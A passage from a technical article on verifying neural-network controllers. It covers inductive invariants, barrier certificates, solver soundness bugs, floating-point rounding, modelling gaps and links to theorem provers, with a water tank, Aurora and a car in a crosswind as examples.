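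Amir and colleagues didn't need induction to show DeepRM's bias towards job 2. They let every input for processor and memory use take any value between 0 and 1, so a single query covered every step.

### Does Aurora eventually speed up?

The proof in the disputed row contradicts the 2021 counterexample of Eliyahu and colleagues, in which Aurora keeps lowering its rate in excellent conditions.

In the inductive query for "eventually raise the rate", a state lacks the good property if conditions are excellent and the output is zero or negative. The 2021 counterexample consists of two identical states of this kind, so it also solves the inductive query. Repeating the state gives a solution for every larger $k$, so this method could not prove the property for the same network and conditions.

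The most likely explanation is that the proof is about the weaker requirement, that the rate eventually *change*. The two formulas differ only in the output:

| | State without the good property | Result in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Eventually change | Excellent conditions, output $= 0$ | No violation up to $k = 10$ |
| Eventually rise | Excellent conditions, output $\le 0$ | Violated at $k = 2$ |

Amir and colleagues write that they proved the two liveness properties that the first version of whiRL could not verify. In 2021, the two properties without a verdict were "eventually change" and, for heavy loss, "eventually lower". "Eventually rise" already had a counterexample at $k = 2$, and their talk slides also put $k = 2$ next to the rise. If the new proof is about "eventually change", it is consistent with that counterexample, because a controller that lowers its rate forever changes it at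 every step.

However, the appendix to the proof gives the condition as output $> 0$, which means a rise. Amir and colleagues also state in the conference version that the property is the same as in the earlier paper.

The networks may differ, and the definition of excellent conditions may also have changed. The 2021 requirement allows the latency inputs to deviate by up to 0.01 from their ideal values, but the later appendix gives the tolerance only as $\epsilon$. A tolerance below 0.01 could exclude the counterexample.

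The published texts don't settle the matter. The code for both tools is public, so somebody could run the old counterexample through the network used in the later proof. Until someone does, it would be unwise to rely on Aurora to speed up.

### Inductive invariants

The doubling system that defeats k-induction is easy to prove safe by another route. The set $x \le 0$ contains the initial state and no bad state, and no step leaves it, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = 0$ there. Such a set is an inductive invariant. In general, a predicate $\mathit{Inv}$ has to meet three conditions:

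$$I(x) \Rightarrow \mathit{Inv}(x), \qquad \mathit{Inv}(x) \wedge T(x, x') \Rightarrow \mathit{Inv}(x'), \qquad \mathit{Inv}(x) \Rightarrow \neg B(x)$$

The system starts inside the invariant set and can't leave it, and the set contains no bad states. Each of these conditions involves at most one transition, so the proof needs only one copy of the network, however long the system runs. Induction with $k = 1$ is the special case in which the invariant is the set of all good states.

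For the tank, $0 \le x \le 0.9$ is an inductive invariant. Levels up to 0.5 rise by 0.3, to at most 0.8, and levels from 0.5 to 0.9 go to $1.3 - x$, which lies between 0.4 and 0.8. This proves that the level never falls below $-0.5$ or reaches 1.

If the second condition fails, the candidate set is wrong, but the system may still be safe. For example, the set $0 \le x \le 0.7$ contains 0.5, which goes to 0.8, outside the set. A larger set solves the problem.

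### Checking an invariant in two halves

The second condition is the hard one, because it contains both the network and the plant. A network verifier may not accept the plant, and a general solver such as Z3 soon gets lost in the network. Zhou and Tripakis therefore separate the two with a "bridge", a predicate on the state $s$ and the action $a$:

$$\mathit{Inv}(s) \wedge a = N(s) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathit{Bridge}(s, a)$$

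$$\mathit{Bridge}(s, a) \wedge E(s, a, s') \;\Rightarrow\; \mathit{Inv}(s')$$

The first half involves only the network, and the second only the plant. If both hold, the invariant is inductive. A bridge always exists for a correct invariant, because in the worst case it can describe the entire network, but then the second half is as hard as the original problem.

The counter modulo 4 showed why a list of possible actions isn't enough: the bridge has to record which actions go with which states. Zhou and Tripakis do this by cutting the invariant into boxes and bounding the network's output on each. Their algorithm starts with the whole invariant as one box and repeats these steps:

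1. AutoLiRPA, the bound calculator inside alpha-beta-CROWN, computes a range for the actions in the box.
2. Z3 checks whether every state in the box, combined with every action in that range, leads back into the invariant. If so, the box is finished.
3. If instead every combination leads out of the invariant, the algorithm stops and rejects the candidate.
4. Otherwise it halves the box along each dimension and adds the pieces to the queue.

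The bounds guarantee the first half of the proof, and Z3 proves the second half box by box. For the tank and the invariant $0 \le x \le 0.9$, the procedure goes like this:

| Levels in the box | Water drained | Next level | Inside 0 to 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.8 | −0.5 to 1.2 | Not always, split |
| 0 to 0.45 | 0 | 0.3 to 0.75 | Yes |
| 0.45 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.8 | −0.05 to 1.2 | Not always, split |
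| 0.45 to 0.675 | 0 to 0.35 | 0.4 to 0.975 | Not always, split |
| 0.675 to 0.9 | 0.35 to 0.8 | 0.175 to 0.85 | Yes |
| 0.45 to 0.5625 | 0 to 0.125 | 0.625 to 0.8625 | Yes |
| 0.5625 to 0.675 | 0.125 to 0.35 | 0.5125 to 0.85 | Yes |

The four finished boxes and their action ranges form the bridge. The ranges for the next level are too wide, as in step-by-step reachability, but the errors don't build up over time because each box only has to lead back into the same fixed set. The proof never has to continue from the widened range.

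The candidate needs some slack, though. The smaller set $0 \le x \le 0.8$ is also an inductive invariant, but a level of 0.5 leads to exactly 0.8, the edge of the set. A box from 0.5 to $0.5 + w$ gives an upper bound of $0.8 + w$, which is outside the set for every width $w > 0$, so the algorithm would keep splitting forever.

Zhou and Tripakis tested the method on their two-dimensional maze. The object starts in a small square and must keep $x$ between 0.22 and 0.98 and $y$ between 0.54 and 0.98. The candidate invariant is a slightly smaller rectangle, in which $x$ runs from 0.25 to 0.95 and $y$ from 0.55 to 0.95. They trained nine controllers for the plain maze and nine for the noisy one, and compared the split method with a single Z3 query, with a limit of one hour:

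| Neurons | Plain maze, single query | Plain maze, two halves | Noisy maze, single query | Noisy maze, two halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 32 | 52 s | 0.7 s | 40 s | 0.8 s |
| 2 × 48 | 410 s | 0.5 s | 3,002 s | 0.4 s |
| 2 × 56 | 1,204 s | 0.4 s | timeout | 0.5 s |
| 2 × 64 | timeout | 0.8 s | timeout | 0.6 s |
| 2 × 128 | timeout | 2.2 s (rejected) | timeout | 1.4 s |
| 2 × 1,024 | timeout | 1.9 s | timeout | 5.2 s |

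The single query timed out on all the larger networks, while the split method never took more than about five seconds. The split method's running time depends more on the number of splits, which ranged from 8 to 102, than on network size.

In one of the 18 cases, the method found that the rectangle was not inductive, though a different invariant might still prove that controller safe. The proofs in the other 17 cases hold for any number of steps. The reachability tool NNV also took a few seconds on the largest plain-maze controller, but covered only 50 steps. On some of the other controllers, NNV and a similar tool, JuliaReach, could not prove safety even for a limited time because their enclosures grew too large.

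The user has to supply the invariant, so these results depend on a good guess. Guessing is easy in the maze because there are only two variables, and a controller that heads for a goal in the interior tends to stay away from the walls. Splitting a box at the midpoint of every dimension also works well with two dimensions, where each split produces four boxes. With Aurora's 30 inputs, one such split would produce more than a billion.

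### Where invariants come from

Finding an inductive invariant is undecidable in general, so tools look for particular kinds. Amir and colleagues use the fact that a query that is SAT for a wide range of values often becomes UNSAT when the range shrinks, and then stays UNSAT for every smaller range. A binary search can find where the answer changes.

We can use binary search to bound the highest level the tank can reach in one step from any state. Starting from the range 0 to 1, we ask whether a step can end at or above 0.5 (SAT), then 0.75 (SAT), 0.875 (UNSAT), 0.8125 (UNSAT) and 0.78125 (SAT). These five queries prove that no step ends at 0.8125 or higher. Adding this fact to the requirement gives the set $-0.5 \le x \le 0.8125$, which is an inductive invariant, so the proof that needed $k = 2$ now works with $k = 1$.

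whiRL 2.0 searches for similar facts about Aurora. In one search it keeps conditions excellent and looks for the largest cut in the sending rate that the network can order. In another it looks for the range of packet loss in which Aurora always slows down. Each search takes a few seconds, since every query covers a single decision. For the same reason, the results are facts about single decisions and say nothing about transitions. Zhou and Tripakis point out that this shortcut depends on special features of networking systems, and that the tool checks a weaker condition than inductiveness.

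The second search also revealed differences between several copies of Aurora that Amir and colleagues had trained on the same data to about the same reward. Some copies failed to slow down only when the highest loss measurement in their history was at least twice the lowest. In others, the failures depended on the absolute size of the measurements. Controllers that earn similar rewards in training can therefore need different invariants.

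A designer can also prove the plant's half of the safety proof first. *Vancomycert* describes a method called VerSAILLE, which starts with a set of permitted actions that a proof assistant has shown to be safe for unlimited time. VerSAILLE turns this set into a requirement on the network, and any network that meets the requirement has the same guarantee. The permitted set serves as the bridge, but a person designs it instead of deriving it from the trained controller. VerSAILLE's demonstrations concern aircraft collision avoidance.

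*Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) automatically computes controlled invariant sets for a related problem, in which the neural network is part of the plant model, correcting a simpler set of equations, and the control input is still free. From each state in such a set, *some* input keeps the system inside the set. These sets are useful for building a safety filter, which overrides dangerous actions, but a given controller may not choose such an input.

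### Barrier certificates

Another approach describes the invariant with a function instead of a list of boxes. A barrier certificate is a function $\varphi$ that is at most 0 on the initial states, positive on the bad states, and never increases along a transition. Every run therefore stays in the set where $\varphi(x) \le 0$, which is an inductive invariant that contains no bad states.

The tank has a simple one, based on the distance from its balance point at 0.65:

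$$\varphi(x) = |x - 0.65| - 0.65$$

Initial levels are at most 0.65 away from the balance point, so $\varphi \le 0$. Levels below $-0.5$ are more than 1.15 away, so $\varphi > 0.5$. Above 0.5, each step moves the level to the opposite side of the balance point, at the same distance. Below 0.5, each step raises the level by 0.3 and leaves it no further from the balance point. So $\varphi$ never increases, which means it stays at or below 0 and the level never falls below $-0.5$.

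For most systems nobody can write down such a function by hand, so researchers train a neural network to be one. Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, combine this idea with k-induction, which lets the function rise for a few steps before it comes down again. With $f$ for one step of the system, $f^k$ for $k$ steps and a small allowance $\varepsilon$, the conditions are:

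$$\begin{aligned}
&\varphi(x) \le 0 && \text{on initial states} \\
&\varphi(x) > (k-1)\,\varepsilon && \text{on bad states} \\
&\varphi(f(x)) \le \varphi(x) + \varepsilon && \text{wherever } \varphi(x) \le (k-1)\,\varepsilon \\
&\varphi(f^k(x)) \le \varphi(x) && \text{wherever } \varphi(x) \le 0
\end{aligned}$$

Every $k$ steps, the function's value along the run is at or below 0. In between, it can rise at most $k - 1$ times, by at most $\varepsilon$ each time, so it never exceeds $(k-1)\,\varepsilon$. The function is above that bound at every bad state, so the run never reaches one. With $k = 1$, the conditions reduce to those of an ordinary certificate.

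A learner and a solver take turns to find the function. The learner trains a small network on sampled states and penalises every sample that breaks a condition. The solver then searches the whole state space for a violation. If it finds one, the learner adds nearby points to the samples and trains again. This loop may never end, but if the solver finds no violation, the certificate is a proof.

In the main experiment, the system has two variables and contains exponentials and squared sines and cosines. The certificate is a network with four hidden neurons, trained on 1,000 samples with $k = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The solver dReal rejected the first attempt and accepted the second, which used 20 more samples. The accepted function failed the ordinary conditions ($k = 1$), so the relaxed conditions accept some functions that the ordinary ones reject. An ordinary certificate for this system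 might still exist. Wooding and colleagues report that the relaxed version usually needed fewer rounds of training.

They don't need the system's equations in advance, but they do need a list of terms that includes every term in those equations. Here, six terms and one noise-free recording of seven steps were enough to build the model. If the list omits a term that the equations contain, the proof applies to the wrong system.

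None of the three examples from Wooding and colleagues contains a neural controller, and the only neural network is the certificate. Applying the method to a system like Aurora would put the controller inside $f$. A short list of terms could hardly describe a controller with many linear pieces, so the user would have to supply the network itself. The condition on $f^k$ would then contain $k$ copies of the network, which brings back the computational burden of unrolling. Wooding and colleagues acknowledge that their method still has the scaling limits of the solvers it relies on.

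## What a verdict of safe or unsafe leaves open

A proof that the system is safe for all time, like a proof for a bounded number of steps, assumes that the solver is correct and that the control loop and its unsafe states are described correctly. If either assumption is wrong, the deployed controller can still fail.

### Errors in the solver

Running the network on the returned input is enough to check a SAT answer, as *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) points out, but a solver bug that causes a wrong UNSAT answer can go unnoticed.

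The annual competition penalises such bugs heavily. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), a correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout earns none and an incorrect answer loses 150. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so when two tools disagree, the organisers replay the counterexample from the tool that reported a violation. If the counterexample is valid, the other tool was wrong.

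These are the incorrect results in the main track for the tools that entered in both 2025 and 2026:

| Tool | 2025, exact replay | 2025, small tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |

The counts also include missing counterexamples, so they overstate the number of wrong verdicts. SobolBox infers UNSAT from samples, and these answers are unsound according to its own description. In the third column, the organisers also accepted counterexamples that missed a violation by up to 0.000001, which turned more UNSAT answers into errors. Ladner and colleagues changed the rule for 2026 so that a counterexample whose output misses by up to 0.0001 still earns points for the tool that found it but no longer counts against other tools.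 Marabou did not enter in either year.

This method catches a false UNSAT only if some other tool finds a counterexample. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) removed that limitation in *SoundnessBench* by training 26 small networks to contain 206 known counterexamples. They kept only those that strong automated attacks failed to find. Any tool that reports UNSAT for a property with one of these counterexamples must have a bug.

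Three tools returned false proofs. Alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT, when splitting on activations, did so for all ten hidden counterexamples in two networks with average pooling. Both relied on AutoLiRPA, the bound calculator that Zhou and Tripakis used for their invariants. AutoLiRPA treated pooling windows as if they never overlapped, but they did in these networks. Its developers have since fixed the bug. The 2023 version of Marabou returned false proofs for 29 of 30 counterexamples in three other networks, perhaps because of its connection to Gurobi. The 2024 version returned none, but it could not run two of those three networks.

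None of the tools failed on the plain fully connected ReLU networks, which most resemble the controllers in this field. That is encouraging, but Zhou and colleagues did not test the older Marabou versions used to produce the 2021 results for Aurora.

### Proofs that another program can check

Marabou can now output a proof with an UNSAT answer. According to Wu and colleagues, the proof is a tree that follows the solver's case splits. Each leaf contains multipliers that combine the linear equations into one that no values within the variable bounds can satisfy.

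Bollig's small network shows how this works. The query was whether $y = h_1 + x_2$ can reach 1.1 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and it needed one split:

- **ReLU off.** Here $h_1 = 0$. The equation $y - h_1 - x_2 = 0$ can't hold, because its left side is at least $1.1 - 0 - 1 = 0.1$.
- **ReLU on.** Here $h_1 = x_1 - x_2$. Adding $h_1 - x_1 + x_2 = 0$ to the first equation gives $y - x_1 = 0$, whose left side is again at least 0.1.

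The multipliers for the two equations are $(1, 0)$ in the first leaf and $(1, 1)$ in the second. A checker only has to confirm that the two leaves cover every case, add the equations using these multipliers, and substitute the bounds. The check doesn't depend on how the solver found the multipliers.

Marabou has a built-in proof checker, and other researchers have since built a formally verified one in the reasoning system Imandra. But Marabou's proof feature did not work with its parallel mode when Wu and colleagues described it, and large unrolled queries are likely to need that mode. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) aims to make proofs practical for larger networks. It uses CORA to replace the network with a simpler over-approximation, and Marabou then produces a proof for that. Making UNSAT proofs mandatory remains a long-term goal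 for the competition.

One can also verify the verifier's own algorithm. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) does this for the part of the tool VERAPAK that cuts the input region into smaller boxes. It uses Dafny, a programming language with automated proofs, to show that the cutting loses no part of the region and that the process always ends. This proof covers every query in advance, whereas a certificate covers only one. But the proof assumes that the external solvers VERAPAK calls for each box are correct.

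The proof also uses real numbers, while VERAPAK is a Python program that uses floating-point numbers. If we cut the range from 0 to 1 into ten pieces with Davis and colleagues' formula in Python, the sixth piece ends at 0.6 and the seventh starts at 0.6000000000000001. This gap is harmless because no double-precision number lies between the two, but the theorem doesn't hold exactly for the code. They therefore also test the code with large numbers of generated inputs.

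### Rounding

The networks have the same problem. Verifiers usually reason about real numbers, but a deployed network typically uses 32-bit floating-point numbers and rounds after every operation. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give a simple example: $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The result also depends on the order of operations, which parallel hardware may change from one run to the next. The paper proves that correct bounds on the real-number network need not contain the output of the deployed one.

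Rounding can break a property that has been proved over the real numbers. For example, the activation function SoftSign, $x / (|x| + 1)$, never decreases as $x$ grows in exact arithmetic. But Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) found in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that in single precision it falls from 0.9375 at $x = 15$ to 0.93749994 at $x = 15.00000286$.

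Researchers have also found violations of verified properties of whole networks. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) darkened images until the verifier MIPVerify could only just prove that small changes would not affect the classification. They then searched near the boundary for images that standard PyTorch code classified differently, and found some within the range that MIPVerify had declared safe.

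A verifier that uses exact arithmetic can still issue false certificates, because the network itself rounds when it runs. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a formally verified certifier that computes with exact fractions. For three normally trained image networks, he found false certificates only for changes of about two millionths or less, and none at the usual sizes of change. He then altered the handwritten-digit network by adding a million to every neuron in its last hidden layer and cancelling this in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but when the computer adds such a large number to a small one, rounding loses some of the small number's digits. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, yet at least 24 of the 9,549 certified test images now had false certificates.

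For an ordinary controller with a few hundred neurons, rounding should therefore matter only very close to a threshold. But some requirements set the threshold at a value where rounding does matter. Aurora, for example, counts as stuck only if its output is exactly 0, and rounding can turn 0 into a tiny number or a tiny number into 0. Rounding also affects the tank that halves its level at each step. Over the real numbers, the tank never repeats a state, but a double-precision simulation reaches the smallest positive number after about 1,075 steps and stays there, because the amount to drain, half of that number, rounds to 0.

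The available remedies protect against different errors. PyRAT rounds its bounds outwards at every operation (*Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, 2024). This protects the proof from the verifier's own rounding errors, but the proof still applies only to the network in real-number arithmetic. Software verifiers can analyse the deployed code itself, but they are far from ready. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 small programs, and they averaged 11% correct and 3% incorrect verdicts.

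A safety margin is more practical. Murray computes the largest possible effect of rounding and requires the network's decision to hold with at least that much extra margin. *Formally Proving Invariant Systemic Properties of Control Programs Using Ghost Code* (2025) likewise first proves control programs correct over the real numbers, then adds a bound on the rounding error.

An inductive invariant with some slack is especially useful here. In the water tank, the invariant is the range of levels from 0 to 0.9, and one step from any of them leads to a level between 0.3 and 0.8, at least 0.1 inside that range. An error of up to 0.1 per step, from rounding or anything else, therefore can't push the level out of the range, however long the tank runs.

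### What the model leaves out

Errors in $T$ can be much larger than rounding errors. Take the same tank, with levels of 0.85 or more as bad states. The original model never exceeds 0.8, so every bounded query returns UNSAT. Each row below changes one detail of the physical tank while the controller stays the same:

| Detail missing from $T$ | A possible run | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Water flows in before the drain opens | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 | 1.1, between the last two states |
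| The sensor can be wrong by 0.05 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.55, 0.85 | 0.85 |
| The sensor reading arrives one step late | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1 | 1.1 |
| A rule shuts the drain for one step after each use | 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7, 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the first row, all the recorded levels are safe, but the tank overflows between them. Adding the peak level $x + 0.3$ to the bad-state condition would detect the overflow. More complicated plants need an analysis of the motion between steps. Earlier work on the camera-guided taxiing aircraft assumed that the controller made one decision per second, and the aircraft travels five metres in that time. As with the braking system, raising the frequency would make the proof harder, so *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) analyses a controller that acts continuously.

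Their method divides the state space into cells and approximates the controller in each cell by a linear function plus an error range. A network verifier can check that the controller's true output falls within this range, and a separate tool then follows the aircraft's continuous motion. If the aircraft could leave the region where the approximation holds, even partway through a time step, the method enlarges the region and repeats the calculation. A generator network replaces the camera, as in the earlier taxiing proofs.

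The other three rows need small changes to $T$. For sensor noise, the network receives $x + e$, where $e$ can be any value from $-0.05$ to 0.05. The highest level is then 0.8 plus the largest sensor error, so this tank tolerates any error below 0.05. For the delay, the state also has to store the previous reading. For the shutdown rule, the state needs one more bit to record whether the drain was just open.

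The problem in the last row is easy to overlook because the override looks like a precaution. Leaving it out of $T$ can cause false alarms, as it might for DeepRM, but it can also invalidate a proof. Retraining or simplifying the network for the verifier, as the whiRL studies did, creates a similar gap between the verified network and the original controller.

### Requirements that don't capture the goal

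A correct proof about a correct model is of little use if the requirement is wrong. Many thresholds are a matter of judgement, and some have little to do with safety. For example, one competition benchmark uses networks that plan the flow of electricity in a power grid, and its designers set the size of the allowed violations partly by testing whether a simple attack could find a counterexample. That makes sense for comparing verifiers, but a grid operator would need a limit based on what the equipment can withstand.

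A requirement can also be too easy to satisfy. Suppose the tank's controller always drains 0.3, so the level never changes. If the level starts between 0 and 0.2, a verifier can prove that the tank never overflows. But the controller never brings the level to between 0.55 and 0.75, as it was supposed to.

The usual remedy is to add a requirement that the controller achieve something, such as reaching the target range within ten steps. It also helps to test the requirements on a few deliberately bad controllers. A drain that never opens should produce a SAT answer, and it does, because the level reaches 1.1. If the constant drain passes every check, a requirement is missing.

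### Using a counterexample

When the verifier returns SAT, the first step is to run the deployed network on each state in the counterexample, preferably on the hardware it will use. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples whose results differed because of rounding, breaking a property on one machine but not on another. Such a difference indicates that the controller has almost no margin there.

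The next step is to replay the whole run in a detailed simulator, with the same initial state and disturbances. If the plant can't follow the run, $T$ is too loose. The fix is to find the first impossible step and add the missing constraint to $T$ for all states. If only that run were excluded, the verifier would probably return a nearly identical one. For Pensieve, the missing constraint could be the rule for buffered video. Any new constraint must be true of the real system, because otherwise a safe verdict would not show that the real system is safe.

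If the run is real, the controller needs to change. One option is to retrain it with the violating states and nearby states as extra examples. Kaulen and colleagues describe cersyve, a toolkit that uses verification results to guide the training of safety certificates for control systems. After retraining, every query has to be run again, because fixing the controller's behaviour in one state can make it worse in others.

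The other option is an override. With bad states at 0.8 or more, the tank had a single counterexample, the run 0.2, 0.5, 0.8. Suppose we add a rule that the drain must release at least 0.05 whenever the level is 0.45 or higher:

- Below 0.45 the drain is shut, and the next level is below 0.75.
- From 0.45 to 0.525 the rule applies, and the next level is $x + 0.25$, at most 0.775.
- Above 0.525 the network already drains more than 0.05, and the next level is $1.3 - x$, which is below 0.775.

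No step now reaches 0.8, so the violation cannot occur in a run of any length. The rule also happens to fix the liveness problem. From the third state on, every run stays between 0.55 and 0.75. An override is easier to analyse than a retrained network because the rest of the controller stays the same. But the override has to be included in $T$ when the queries are run again, and a badly chosen rule could cause a new failure, as the shutdown rule did.

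### Connecting the network to a proof of the whole system

A designer can, as in VerSAILLE, verify the controller with a network verifier and the rest of the system with a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical arguments step by step. Earlier work joined the two proofs by hand, so the property the verifier checked could differ from the one assumed in the system proof.

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues automate this connection in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026). The user writes the requirement on the network once, in their language Vehicle, which translates it into a training objective, queries for Marabou, and a statement for any of four theorem provers: Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL or Imandra.

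Their main example is a car in a crosswind. Let $p$ be its sideways position, $v$ its sideways velocity, $w$ the wind speed and $s$ the sensor's reading of the position. At each step,

$$w' = w + g, \qquad p' = p + v + w', \qquad s' = p' + e', \qquad v' = v + N(s', s)$$

The wind changes by at most 1 ($|g| \le 1$), and the sensor is off by at most 0.25 ($|e'| \le 0.25$). The requirement on the network is

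$$|s'| \le 3.25 \,\wedge\, |s| \le 3.25 \;\Rightarrow\; |N(s', s) + 2s' - s| < 1.25$$

This mentions only the network's inputs and output, so a verifier can check it with one copy of the network. To see why it keeps the car on the road, write $N(s', s) = -2s' + s + d$, with $|d| < 1.25$. Inserting this into the equations gives the position one step later:

$$p'' = g' - 2e' + e + d$$

The old position, velocity and wind speed all cancel out. The remainder is less than $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 3$ in absolute value. The car therefore stays within 3 units of the centre, the next reading is at most 3.25, and the same argument applies again. A network that always returned 0 would fail this requirement, for example at $s' = 1$ and $s = 0$.

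Daggitt and colleagues proved in all four provers that the car stays safe for unlimited time. In Rocq, they also proved that a medical device whose state changes continuously is safe, and this proof covers the times between steps as well.

Vehicle closes the gap between the two proofs, since both use the same requirement. The theorem prover also removes the limit on the number of steps, and the model can include sensor noise, wind and conventional software. But the theorem prover can't check whether the wind really changes by at most 1, or whether staying on the road is the right goal.

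The proof about the network still comes from an external verifier, which uses real arithmetic and so ignores rounding. A slightly stricter requirement, such as 1.24 instead of 1.25, would leave a margin of 0.01 for rounding errors. The verified checker for Marabou's proofs could be a good way to catch errors in the solver, particularly as it runs in Imandra, one of the provers that Vehicle supports.
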